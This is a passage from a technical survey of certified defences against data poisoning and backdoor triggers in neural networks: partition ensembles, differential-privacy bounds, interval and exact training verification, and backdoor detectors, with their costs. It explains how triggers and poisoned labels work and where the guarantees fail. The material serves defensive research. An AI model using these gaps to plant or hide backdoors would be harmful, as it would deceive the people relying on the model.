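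On MNIST with one-pixel triggers, PECAN with 3,000 parts certified more digits than BagFlip against edits to up to 0.63% of the training set. Only BagFlip certified any digits between 0.98% and 1.63%. The PECAN team attributes the difference mainly to the attacks each method covers, since PECAN also allows insertions and deletions and counts each edit as two changes. They acknowledge that PECAN's radii are small on CIFAR-10 and the malware data, and that PECAN with CROWN-IBP works only on simple networks and does not extend to ImageNet.

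### Splitting the features

Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* partitions the features among base models, training each model on all the examples and labels but only its own share of the features. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, 256 base models could each receive four pixel positions.

A feature that the attacker alters can therefore affect only one base model, however many training examples contain the change. The radius is again half the lead, rounded down, with the usual adjustment for ties, but it is now a number of features. A feature altered in both the training data and the test input counts once, because both changes reach the same model. A trigger that uses the same features as the poison therefore adds nothing to the number of altered features.

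Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a network of sensors in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter that feature in every training example and test input. DPA could not certify anything against this attack, because every part of its training set would contain poison. Partitioning the features instead limits the loss to one vote.

The median certified radius was 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on MNIST. On two tables of numerical data, it was four features for weather and three for house prices. The best earlier defences that covered only changes to the test input reached 10 pixels on both image datasets and one feature on both tables. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that adding protection against poisoning caused little or no loss of accuracy compared with these defences.

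The white 3-by-3 square from the earlier example occupies nine positions, which is within the median radius on both image datasets, but the main certificate does not cover the false labels that went with it.

How well a feature partition works depends on how accurately a model can classify an input from a few of its features. Zhang and colleagues tested one on their three-feature malware attack. It gave correct, certified answers for 76.4% of clean files, compared with PECAN's 42.4%, and let through only 0.7% of the triggered malware. On images with larger patches it certified nothing, because each base model saw only four pixels of a photograph or 14 pixels of a digit and could do little more than guess.

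### Training and testing as two private steps

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) gives a general way to combine a limit on the poison with a limit on the trigger. It builds on differential privacy, a method for publishing results from personal data without revealing whose data was used.

A randomised computation is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Let X and X′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set of possible results B, the definition requires

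P(result in B, given X) ≤ e^ε · P(result in B, given X′) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The same inequality that limits what an observer can learn about one person's record also limits how much one poisoned example can change the result, so it helps with robustness too.

A trade-off function fully describes how much a result reveals about whether the data were altered, which a single pair of ε and δ describes only roughly. In the guessing game from RAB's proof, a player sees a result and guesses whether the data were clean or altered. The trade-off function f(α) is the lowest possible rate of missed alterations for a player who raises false alarms on clean data at rate α. It equals 1 − α if the result reveals nothing about the alteration and 0 if the result always reveals it.

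For a test image with Gaussian noise, let S be the size of the trigger divided by the noise level σ. The trade-off function is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − S)

A classifier's votes can serve as the player's guesses, with any vote other than "stop" counted as "altered". If 95% of the votes on clean data are for "stop", the false-alarm rate is 5%. After an attack, each remaining vote for "stop" is a miss, so the share of votes for "stop" cannot fall below f(0.05).

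### A theorem for partitions and noise

The framework treats DPA as a random choice of one of its k base models. If the attacker makes r changes to the training data, this choice lands on an affected model with probability at most r/k. The defender then adds noise to the test image. If f is the trade-off function of the noise, the theorem gives the combined function as

f_joint(α) = (1 − r/k) · f(α / (1 − r/k))

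when α is at most 1 − r/k, and zero otherwise. The factor in front removes the affected models' votes. Inside the brackets, the wrong votes make up a larger share because, in the worst case, they all came from the models that remain.

Suppose there are two classes and 100 parts, the trigger is half the size of the noise level, and at least 95% of the votes are for "stop". Ten poisoned examples leave at least 90% of the models unaffected, and at most 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%, of those models' votes are wrong. The noise formula lowers the share of correct votes among them from 94.4% to Φ(1.593 − 0.5), or 86.3%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives "stop" at least 78% of all the votes, so the certificate holds. With 40 poisoned examples, the wrong share is at most 8.3%, the noise formula gives 81.1%, and "stop" is guaranteed only 49% of all the votes. That is short of a majority, so the prediction can't be certified,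 although a real attack of that size might not change it.

The theorem counts replacing a training example as one change, but a defender who uses DPA's hash should still count it as two.

### Noise inside the training run

The framework also gives certificates for DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch and calculates how each example would change the network's parameters. DP-SGD modifies this process in three ways.

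1. It includes each example in a batch independently, with a small probability γ.
2. It scales down any example's adjustment that exceeds a fixed size.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the combined adjustment.

An inserted example is therefore absent from most batches and has a limited, noisy effect on the others. The defender trains many networks this way, adds noise to the test image, and takes a vote.

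DP-SGD can use all the training data for every network, but the influence of the poison accumulates over thousands of steps. The CIFAR-10 experiments used an average batch of 128 out of 50,000 images, and noise three times the maximum adjustment. According to the paper, each step then behaves much like simple Gaussian noise. Under that approximation, after eight passes through the data, r poisoned examples have the same effect as a trigger with S of about 0.048r. To account for both the poison and a real trigger, the defender squares the two values of S, adds them and takes the square root.

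The table applies these formulas to a two-class task. It shows the largest number of insertions and deletions the defender can certify when both methods have the same vote share.

| Trigger size divided by σ | DPA, 100 parts, 95% vote | DPA, 100 parts, 80% vote | DP-SGD, 95% vote | DP-SGD, 80% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no trigger) | 44 | 29 | 34 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| 1 | 27 | none | 27 | none |
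| 1.5 | 7 | none | 14 | none |

A faint trigger barely reduces DPA's budget when the vote is nearly unanimous, but it halves the budget when the winner has 80% of the vote. Certified accuracy depends on how many test images have a large enough majority, so it can fall sharply on a difficult dataset. The table also understates the trigger's effect, because the noise used to mask the trigger usually makes the vote less decisive.

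As with RAB, this kind of noise can't certify against bright triggers. Reducing S to 1 for the white 3-by-3 square requires σ = 3. In one of the paper's MNIST experiments, the trigger's size is only 0.2, which could be a single pixel changed by a fifth of the range.

For joint attacks, the paper plots certified accuracy against the number of inserted or deleted examples, with a separate curve for each trigger size. On CIFAR-10, it compares DPA using 100 parts with DP-SGD after ten passes through the data. On MNIST, it uses DPA with 100 and 130 parts and DP-SGD after eight passes. Another MNIST experiment covers small edits to existing training images and also adds noise to those images. For poisoning without a trigger, the new analysis of DP-SGD certifies more than an earlier one, even though the earlier one underestimated the combined influence of several poisoned examples.

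All of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the certificates cover only the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data. The DP-SGD networks also kept their normalisation statistics from ImageNet so that one poisoned image could not affect how the network processed the other images in its batch.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists several limitations. Certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate the vote, though the defender can do this in advance and in parallel. The work also grows with the budget, because a budget of r requires checking r + 1 cases, from r insertions and no deletions to no insertions and r deletions. The randomness can also lower accuracy, and the paper leaves reducing that loss to better training methods.

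## Bounding the training run and checking a finished model

Most of the certificates described so far require the defender to train many models and let them vote. The alternative is to train one model as usual and calculate, for each weight, a range containing every value that poisoned data within the attack budget could have given it. If all the models within those ranges make the same prediction on a test input, no attack within the budget could have changed it. Neither approach helps a defender who receives a finished model from someone else, so other methods check the trained network for backdoors.

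### Two training steps with one weight

For example, a model might have a single weight w and predict a number by multiplying its input by w. Its only training example has input 1 and target 2, and the attacker can move the target anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2. Training starts at w = 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is w minus the target, and each step subtracts half the gradient from w.

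In the first step, the gradient lies between 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 and 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Subtracting half of it puts w between 1.4 and 1.6.

In the second step, w is uncertain too, so the gradient lies between 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8 and 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. Interval arithmetic combines the worst cases, giving a new lower limit of 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 and an upper limit of 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0. The range grows from 0.2 wide after one step to 0.5 after two.

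Some of this widening is an artefact. To reach 2.0, w would have to be 1.6 at the start of the step and 1.4 in the gradient, but w has the same value in both places. The new weight is half the old weight plus half the target, so its actual range is 1.6 to 1.9.

| Steps | Interval bounds on w | True range of w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 2.35 | 1.7 to 2.05 |
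| 10 | −9.3 to 13.3 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Suppose the model answers "stop" whenever its prediction for input 1 is above 1.45. The interval bounds certify this answer after two steps but not after three, although no attack could bring the weight below 1.7. The bounds are sound, because they always contain the true range, but incomplete. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods "certification" and keeps the word "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete.

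### From one weight to a network

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) carries intervals through the training of a whole network. Each feature of each training example starts as a small interval, and the program computes intervals for every layer, the loss, the gradients and the updated weights. The test input is also an interval, so the certificate jointly covers changes to the training data and the test input. It assumes that the attacker can alter every training example, but can change each feature only slightly and cannot change the labels.

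The team tested FullCert with three-layer networks on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking half circles, and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Certified accuracy on Two-Moons was 75% when every coordinate could change by 0.001. On the digits, it was 60% when every pixel could change by 0.0001, compared with about 50% for guessing. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

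Lorenz and colleagues attribute the small budgets to the effect in the table above. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a weight's range cannot shrink during training. They also show that the usual argument that training converges can fail once a weight's range overlaps the range of its best values. Fewer training steps therefore give tighter bounds, and starting from a network pretrained on 100 clean examples gave higher certified accuracy.

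FullCert describes itself as the first deterministic certifier against attacks on both training and test data. PECAN gave deterministic certificates against such joint attacks a year earlier, but it needed an ensemble of models trained on separate partitions of the data, whereas FullCert analyses a single training run.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, developed a similar method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), for attackers who can poison only some of the examples, up to n in each training batch. For every weight, AGT computes how far each example could push the gradient if poisoned, and adds up the n largest pushes. This overestimates the attacker's combined effect on the weights, because the n examples that most affect one weight are unlikely to be the n that most affect another.

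AGT can also cover examples with arbitrary content, including bright triggers and false labels, if the defender caps each example's gradient. With a cap of 1 and a batch of 100, replacing five examples can change a weight's average gradient by at most 0.1.

Percentages are easy to misread when poisoned examples are counted per batch. A certificate for 600 poisoned examples in each batch of 6,000 covers any 600 in the whole dataset, but not every attack that poisons 10% of a larger dataset, because more than 600 of the poisoned examples could land in the same batch.

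AGT's bounds are useful only under unusual training conditions. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches and fewer passes through the data than normal, and they note that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially as networks get deeper. They trained their MNIST model for only three gradient steps, each on all 60,000 images. They also compared AGT with Deep Partition Aggregation as a defence against false labels and found no setting in which AGT did better, though the partition defence used 3,000 models.

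Their backdoor experiment used retinal scans. They first trained a small convolutional network to separate normal from abnormal scans, using clean data that lacked one disease. They then retrained its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing disease and might be poisoned. With about 600 false labels per batch, certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining.

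The network had much less protection against triggers. A test-time change of 0.009 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two grey levels, brought certified accuracy below 50%. This happened even without any poison, and although the pretraining method was meant to make the network robust to small changes. Sosnin and colleagues point out that a tighter verifier at test time could improve this result.

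### Solving each step exactly

In the one-weight example, the false widening disappears if the defender treats w as the same number everywhere in a step. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) does this for networks. At each training step, it writes the predictions, loss, gradients and updates as equations and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. A network with 100 weights therefore requires solving 200 optimisation problems per step.

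Their worked example has two inputs, each between 0 and 2. One neuron adds the inputs. Another subtracts the second input from the first and replaces any negative result with zero. The network's output is the second neuron's value minus the first neuron's. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, giving ranges of 0 to 4 and 0 to 2, so it bounds the output between −4 and 2. The exact maximum is 0. An output of 2 would require inputs that add up to 0 and differ by 2, which is impossible because neither input can be negative.

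MIBP-Cert is exact only within a single training step. Between steps, it keeps a separate range for each weight and ignores relationships between weights, because solving the entire run at once would take too long. The ranges can still shrink during training, and the team saw none of the runaway growth that interval arithmetic can cause.

They compared the three methods on Two-Moons, using networks with two layers of 20 neurons. The table shows certified accuracy.

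| Largest change to each coordinate | FullCert | AGT | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

MIBP-Cert's extra precision doesn't help at small budgets, but at the largest it adds 9.9 points over FullCert and 12.4 over AGT. The comparison may be slightly unfair to FullCert because its figures come from the earlier paper, where certified accuracy also accounted for changes to the test point. On breast cancer data with 30 measurements per patient, changes of up to 0.01 reduced MIBP-Cert's certified accuracy from 95% to 51%, and FullCert's to 38%.

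MIBP-Cert can also describe attackers that the other two methods cannot, such as one who can alter only images of a particular class. Lorenz and colleagues used this flexibility on a health survey of 714 older adults. They assumed that respondents might have overstated their mental health by one grade, and could still guarantee that 91.5% of the model's predictions would not change.

### Solving the whole run exactly

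Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the poisoning, the training run and the test into one optimisation problem. In mixed-integer programming, a solver looks for the best values of a set of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Here the variables describe everything that happens between the clean dataset and the final answers:

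- For each training example, a variable that is 1 if the attacker changed it and 0 otherwise, together with its possibly altered features and label. The first of these variables can add up to at most n, the poison budget.
- For each training step, the weights, predictions, losses and gradients. For networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, further 0-or-1 variables record which neurons are active.
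- For each test input, the final model's answer.

Equations and inequalities relate these variables exactly as the training program does. The solver then searches for the poisoned dataset that causes the most test errors.

During the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found so far, which someone could actually carry out, and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. It gets the limit by temporarily relaxing some constraints. Suppose that, with 40 test points, the worst known attack causes six errors and the limit is nine. The defender can then already certify 31 correct answers. If the solver continues until both numbers are seven, certified accuracy is exactly 33 out of 40.

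The method is sound because the limit is valid no matter when the solver stops, although stopping early may make the certificate pessimistic. It is complete because the equations describe the training run exactly, so the two numbers meet at the true worst case if the solver has enough time.

To cover backdoors, the defender also treats the test inputs as variables, within a limit on the trigger. The solver then optimizes over the poison and the trigger together, which gives a joint certificate. A further constraint could force every test input to carry the same trigger, as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Sosnin and colleagues describe the extension to backdoors, but their experiments cover only attacks without a trigger.

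The experiments use only linear models and training sets of 80 to 320 examples, with a time limit of one hour per problem. On a version of Two-Moons with 100 training points, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for fewer than six label flips. There are more than a billion ways to flip six of 100 labels, but only about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four, few enough to try them all on such a small model. The team notes that exhaustive search can sometimes finish the proof at these smaller budgets.

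Even so, the exact method improves greatly on the earlier bounds in these settings. Interval and related methods certified 0% of the test points in every experiment, which the team attributes to the small size of the datasets. The solver can use the earlier bounds as its starting limits, so its certificates are never weaker than theirs. It also produces the worst-case attack. On a diabetes dataset, for instance, the most disruptive attack with 50 altered targets made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

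### One seed and one order

All four methods certify a training run with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. The attacker can know both. If the defender retrains with a different random seed, the old certificate does not apply to the new model.

The exact method also assumes that each poisoned example replaces a clean one and that the others keep their positions. Many training programs shuffle the entire dataset, so inserting one example can move all the others, even with the same seed. To cover insertions, a defender would have to prevent this, much as a partition defence uses a hash to keep clean examples in the same partitions.

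### Detecting a backdoor with a guarantee

A buyer who receives only a finished model cannot bound its training. The detector *CBD* is designed for this situation. It uses the model and a small set of clean images, requires no training data, and allows for an attacker who fully controlled the training.

Successful triggers often still work when the image is noisy and change the image only a little, and the detector relies on both properties. If adding the trigger moves an image a short distance into a large region that the model assigns to the attacker's class, adding random noise to the original image will often move it into that region too.

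To measure this, the defender takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records how often the model predicts each class. Averaging these shares over all the images gives one number per class, and the largest is called the local dominant probability. Suppose a clean model with four classes is right on 94% of the noisy copies of each image and spreads its errors evenly over the other classes. Every class then averages 25%. If a backdoored model predicts the fourth class for 40% of the copies of the other three images and 97% of the copies of that class's own image, the fourth class averages 54%.

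To decide how large a value is suspicious, the defender trains backdoor-free "shadow" models on their clean images and calculates the same statistic for each. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the detector flags the inspected model if its value exceeds at least 95 of theirs. Shadow models are trained on little data and sometimes have unusually high values, so the defender can discard some of the highest. If they discard 20, the inspected model's value only has to exceed 76 of the remaining 80.

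Xiang and colleagues prove that the alarm must go off if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here Δ is the size of the trigger, σ is the noise level, and s is the value the model has to exceed. π is the lowest share of noisy copies of any image carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class, so it measures how well the trigger withstands noise. The proof uses the same limit on the effect of Gaussian noise as RAB.

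If σ is 1, s is 0.5 and π is 0.84, the guarantee covers triggers smaller than 1. The white 3-by-3 square from earlier has size 3, so the guarantee would cover it only if the model gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.87% of the noisy copies.

A detector that always raised an alarm would satisfy any such guarantee, so the team also bounds the rate of false alarms. The bound assumes that shadow models tend to have higher values than fully trained honest models, and it varies with the random set of shadow models. With 100 shadow models, the bound averages 5.9%, but discarding the 20 with the highest values raises the average to 24.8%.

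The main experiment used faint random patterns with a size of at most 0.75. The guarantee covered up to 98% of the backdoored models on traffic signs, 84% on house numbers, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet. These are the best results over several noise levels. The attacks poisoned between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training data because weaker attacks often failed to plant such patterns.

The next table shows results for more familiar triggers, with the highest fifth of the shadow values discarded. The first figure is the share of backdoored models the detector caught, and the figure in brackets is the share it was guaranteed to catch.

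| | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square, as in *BadNets* | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| False alarms on honest models | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The detector often catches the small square, but the guarantee rarely covers it on traffic signs because the square changes the image too much. Each group had only 20 models, so the 25% on CIFAR-10 means five false alarms.

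An attacker can also choose a trigger that does not withstand noise. The detector misses WaNet, an attack that subtly warps each image, and the guarantee does not cover it. But adding noise to the test images and taking a majority vote greatly weakened WaNet with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues hope that detection guarantees for strong triggers and certified training against weak ones could eventually cover all attacks together. The detection method also assumes a single trigger and a single target class.

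### Proving that no trigger exists

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove that a network has no trigger of a given size that works on more than a given share of images. The trigger has to be the same patch in the same position on every image, but its pixels can have any values.

Their method combines proof with random sampling. The defender draws five images at random, tries to prove that no patch can fool the network on all five, and repeats this with new draws. Suppose some patch makes the network answer "speed limit" on 90% of images. It would fool the network on all five images in a draw with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the proof could succeed on at most about 41% of draws. If the proof succeeds much more often than that, a patch with a 90% success rate is very unlikely to exist.

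For each draw, the program tries every position for the patch. It bounds the network's outputs over all possible pixel values and works out the conditions a patch must meet to fool the network on each image. If no patch can meet all five sets of conditions, the draw is safe. Otherwise, the program searches for an actual trigger and tests it on the full set of test images. The final verdict is safe, unsafe or unknown.

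For one MNIST network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, ruling out the digit 0 as a backdoor target took 95 draws. That is the fewest the stopping rule allows, so the proof must have succeeded on every draw. Ruling out the digit 2 took 188.

Drawing more than five images slows each proof, but a proof with only one is likely to fail, because some patch can usually make even a network without a backdoor misclassify a single image.

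Pham and Sun could verify most of their clean MNIST networks and found working triggers in the backdoored ones. They also found triggers with fairly high success rates in some networks that nobody had deliberately backdoored. This is another reason for caution about data-only certificates, which protect against backdoors only if the trigger cannot fool a clean model.

### A cleared model and a certified prediction

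These checks need no poison budget. Their results concern the network as delivered, so they apply even if the attacker poisoned half of the training data or wrote the weights by hand. This makes the checks suitable against the contractor in the yellow-square attack, whom certificates on the training data do not cover.

But clearing a model does not certify any particular prediction. Suppose Pham and Sun's method clears a traffic-sign network of patches that work on at least 90% of images. There could still be a sticker that works on 80% of stop signs, or one designed for a single sign. A joint certificate for that sign would guarantee that neither sticker changes its prediction, as long as the sticker and the poison are both within the certificate's limits. It would not show whether the network has a backdoor that works on other signs.

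When CBD raises no alarm, it similarly rules out only triggers that satisfy the inequality. The buyer does not know how large any trigger is or how well it withstands noise, so they cannot tell a clean model from one with a trigger outside the guarantee.

Proving more than this is difficult even in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has a patch trigger is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even a correctly guessed patch would still have to be checked on every possible image. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), formal verifiers either run out of time or give uselessly loose bounds beyond roughly ten million parameters, which excludes all current large language models. The survey adds that a proof about a network's source description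 does not cover the compiled program, since a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor after the check.

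## Counting the compute

Defences that rely on voting need many models and usually run all of them on every input. Methods that analyse a single training run avoid this, but they replace ordinary arithmetic with slower operations. Which method needs the least compute therefore depends on whether training, proofs or routine predictions make up most of the defender's workload.

### A cost table

The table counts in units of one undefended model. Training that model once on all the data costs 1, running it on one input costs 1, and storing it takes 1. The letters stand for:

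- N, the number of models in methods that sample models at random, often 1,000
- k, the number of parts in a partition defence
- n, the number of training examples, and s, the number in each bagging sample
- d, the number of models that each example reaches in Finite Aggregation
- b, the cost of computing with ranges instead of single numbers, roughly 2 to 4
- a, the number of altered copies of each image that DP-SGD processes per step

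| Method | Training | Certifying one input | Answering one input | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the training data (RAB) | N | N | N | N |
| Noise on the finished model (CRFL) | 1 | N | N | 1 |
| Bagging, with or without noise | Ns/n | N | N | N |
| Partition defence (DPA) | 1 | k | k | k |
| Finite Aggregation | d | kd | kd | kd |
| Feature partition | 1 to k | 1 to k | 1 to k | up to k |
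| Partition with a verifier (PECAN) | b | kb | k | k |
| DP-SGD with test noise | aN | N | N | N |
| Bounds on one training run | b | b | 1 | 3 |
| Exact verification of one run | 1 | up to one retraining per possible attack | 1 | 1 |
| Exact nearest neighbours | 0 | n to n² steps | n to n² steps | the training set |

For most rows, the training compute is the number of models times the share of the data each is trained on. RAB trains N models on full-sized noisy copies of the data, which gives N. DPA trains k models on 1/k of the data each, which gives 1. Finite Aggregation trains kd models on 1/k of the data each, which gives d. Bagging with 1,000 models, each trained on 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images, gives about 1.7. A feature partition trains k models on every example, which gives k unless the models need less compute as their inputs shrink.

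The published RAB experiments used much less compute than training N networks normally would. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned each of 1,000 networks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, so one epoch across all of them covered 50,000 images, the same as one epoch for a single ordinary network. Certifying with the full CIFAR-10 training set in this way would take 1,000 times as much compute.

Data augmentation further increases the compute DP-SGD needs. To improve accuracy, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* used 50 altered copies of each image at every step, so eight passes through the data took as much compute as 400 ordinary passes. In the same experiments, each DPA model made at most 400 passes over its own part of the data, so training the whole DPA ensemble took at most as much compute as 400 passes over the full dataset. One DP-SGD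 network therefore took about as much compute to train as the entire DPA ensemble, and the certificate needs many such networks. The r + 1 cases for a budget of r do not depend on the test input, so the defender works through them only once.

The factor b comes from interval arithmetic. The smallest and largest products of two ranges are always products of their endpoints, so each multiplication becomes up to four. A method that bounds the training run also stores a lower and an upper limit beside every weight, which is why the figure under storage is 3. MIBP-Cert is more precise but increases compute by far more than b, since it solves two optimisation problems per weight at every step.

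Exact verification needs the most compute because the number of possible attacks grows quickly with the attacker's budget. A solver can rule out most of them without trying each one, but this isn't guaranteed in the worst case, and published solvers have handled at most a few hundred training examples.

Voting methods need no more compute to certify an input than to answer it, because both use the same vote. A defender who wants only the answer can stop once no other class can win. With 50 models, a unanimous vote is settled after 26, so this saves at most about half the compute. In PECAN, however, the verifier adds compute to every certificate. If PECAN must abstain whenever it has no certificate, the compute for every query is kb.

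### Measured times for DPA

Levine and Feizi report the training time per part on a single GPU. The totals below are this time multiplied by the number of parts.

| Dataset | Parts | Minutes per part | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.49 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 2.64 | 2.2 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 1.60 | 2.7 |
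| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.33 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.27 | 13.5 |

The total training time for CIFAR-10 rises fourfold across the three rows, even though the number of images stays the same, because each training run takes time to start and finish, however small the part. A linear fit to the CIFAR-10 figures gives an overhead of roughly 15 to 20 seconds per model and a training time of about an hour for one network on all 50,000 images. By that estimate, training on 50 parts takes slightly longer than training one ordinary model, and training on 1,000 parts takes about five times as long as one ordinary model. With 50 GPUs, a defender could train on all 50 parts at the same time and finish in a minute and a half.

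At an hour per network, 1,000 noisy trainings on all of CIFAR-10 would take one GPU about six weeks.

### Narrower models

DPA uses a lot of compute per query because it runs k models, each as large as the undefended one. A model trained on a sixteenth of the data may not need to be that large, so *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* divides the width of every layer (its number of channels or neurons) by the square root of k.

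The square root comes from the number of multiplications in a layer. A layer with w inputs and w outputs needs about w² of them, because every output depends on every input. Dividing w by √k divides this number by k, so k narrow models together use as much compute per query as one wide model. During training, each narrow model uses 1/k of the compute per image and sees 1/k of the images, so training all k should take 1/k of the usual compute.

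Wang and Feizi used the rule for their ImageNet ensembles, which they ran on one GPU. The inference times are for all 50,000 validation images. The last column gives an estimate for full-width models, which is the single model's 13.6 seconds multiplied by the number of parts.

| Parts | Width | Total training | Inference | Inference at full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 13.6 s |
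| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 41 s |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s | 54 s |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 95 s |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s | 122 s |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 218 s |

Training an ensemble took less time than training the single model, and narrowing the networks itself reduced accuracy only slightly. But the savings were far smaller than the rule predicts, because each narrow model ran only about 2.8 times as fast as the wide one instead of 16 times. Under the rule, sixteen models should have taken 20 minutes to train and 13.6 seconds for inference.

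Wang and Feizi attribute the shortfall to the parts of the network whose compute grows with w instead of w². The last layer must output 1,000 class scores, however narrow the rest of the network is. Dividing the width by four therefore divides this layer's compute only by four, and 16 copies of it use four times as much compute as the original. The first layer scales similarly because the number of colour channels is fixed. With fewer classes, the rule would hold down to smaller widths.

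Some of the running time is probably not spent on arithmetic. Processing 512 images at once instead of 128 cut the inference time of the 16 models from 119.4 to 77.9 seconds, but that of the single model only from 14.8 to 13.6 seconds. The narrow models seem to have left much of the GPU idle. The rule should therefore work better for wide networks, and the training times are consistent with this. Training on the full dataset took 1.6 times as long when the width doubled from 64 to 128, and 2.4 times as long when it doubled again, which is closer to the theoretical factor of four but still below it.

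### Nearest neighbours without sampling

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take a vote among the K most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues can calculate RAB's vote shares exactly, without training or sampling any models.

The algorithm relies on each training example getting its own independent noise. The squared distance from the test input to a noisy training example then follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, so the chance that the example lands within any given range of distances has a formula. The algorithm divides distances into L levels, 200 in the experiments, and calculates each example's chance of landing in each level.

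Take K = 1, two training images and three levels. The stop sign lands in the near, middle and far levels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the speed-limit sign they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Ties go to the stop sign. The stop sign is then the nearest neighbour with probability

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.93.

With two classes, RAB's formula gives a radius of 1.48σ for this share. If the defender had sampled 1,000 models and 930 had voted "stop", the cautious lower bound would be about 90% and the radius would be 1.28σ.

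When K is larger, the algorithm treats each example in turn as the K-th nearest. For every class, it calculates the chance that a given number of its examples are closer, updating that chance one training example at a time. Because the noise is independent, the algorithm can multiply the results for the different classes. It then adds up all the cases in which a class wins to get that class's exact share of the vote.

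With C classes, the running time is at most proportional to K^(2+C) · n² · L · C. Because of the n² factor, ten times as much training data takes up to 100 times as long, though for K = 1 a faster version takes time proportional to n. The bound is loose when there are many classes. For K = 3, the first factor rises from 81 with two classes to 531,441 with ten, but three neighbours can be divided among ten classes in only 220 ways.

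For K = 3, certifying one input took 2.5 seconds. Weber and colleagues say this is two to three times faster than sampling on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10, which implies that sampling took about 15 to 18 seconds with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks.

This speed is of little use if the classifier is poor. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours on raw pixels reached 18.8% clean accuracy and certified under 2% of the inputs on which the attack had worked. On email word counts, clean accuracy was 98.4% and certified accuracy on such inputs was 33% to 42%.

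### A cheap exact certificate for false labels

Exact verification also takes little compute in one case involving neural networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses the fact that, with suitable training, an infinitely wide network behaves like a much simpler classifier. This classifier multiplies each training label, coded as +1 or −1, by the similarity between its image and the test input, then adds up the results. Under strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier fits individual examples, changing a label changes only that label's term in the sum.

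Suppose five labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first two lowers the total to 3 and then to −3, which changes the answer. No single flip can do this, so the radius is exactly one. The defender can find the radius by sorting the contributions and flipping the largest first, without checking all 32 ways to label five images. This calculation is still quick for 50,000 images.

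The method can also reduce the number of models needed. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a related kind of wide network, an ensemble of ten parts had a median radius of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. The smaller ensemble would run a hundredth as many models per query. It had the larger radius only with strong regularisation, and more parts helped when regularisation was weak.

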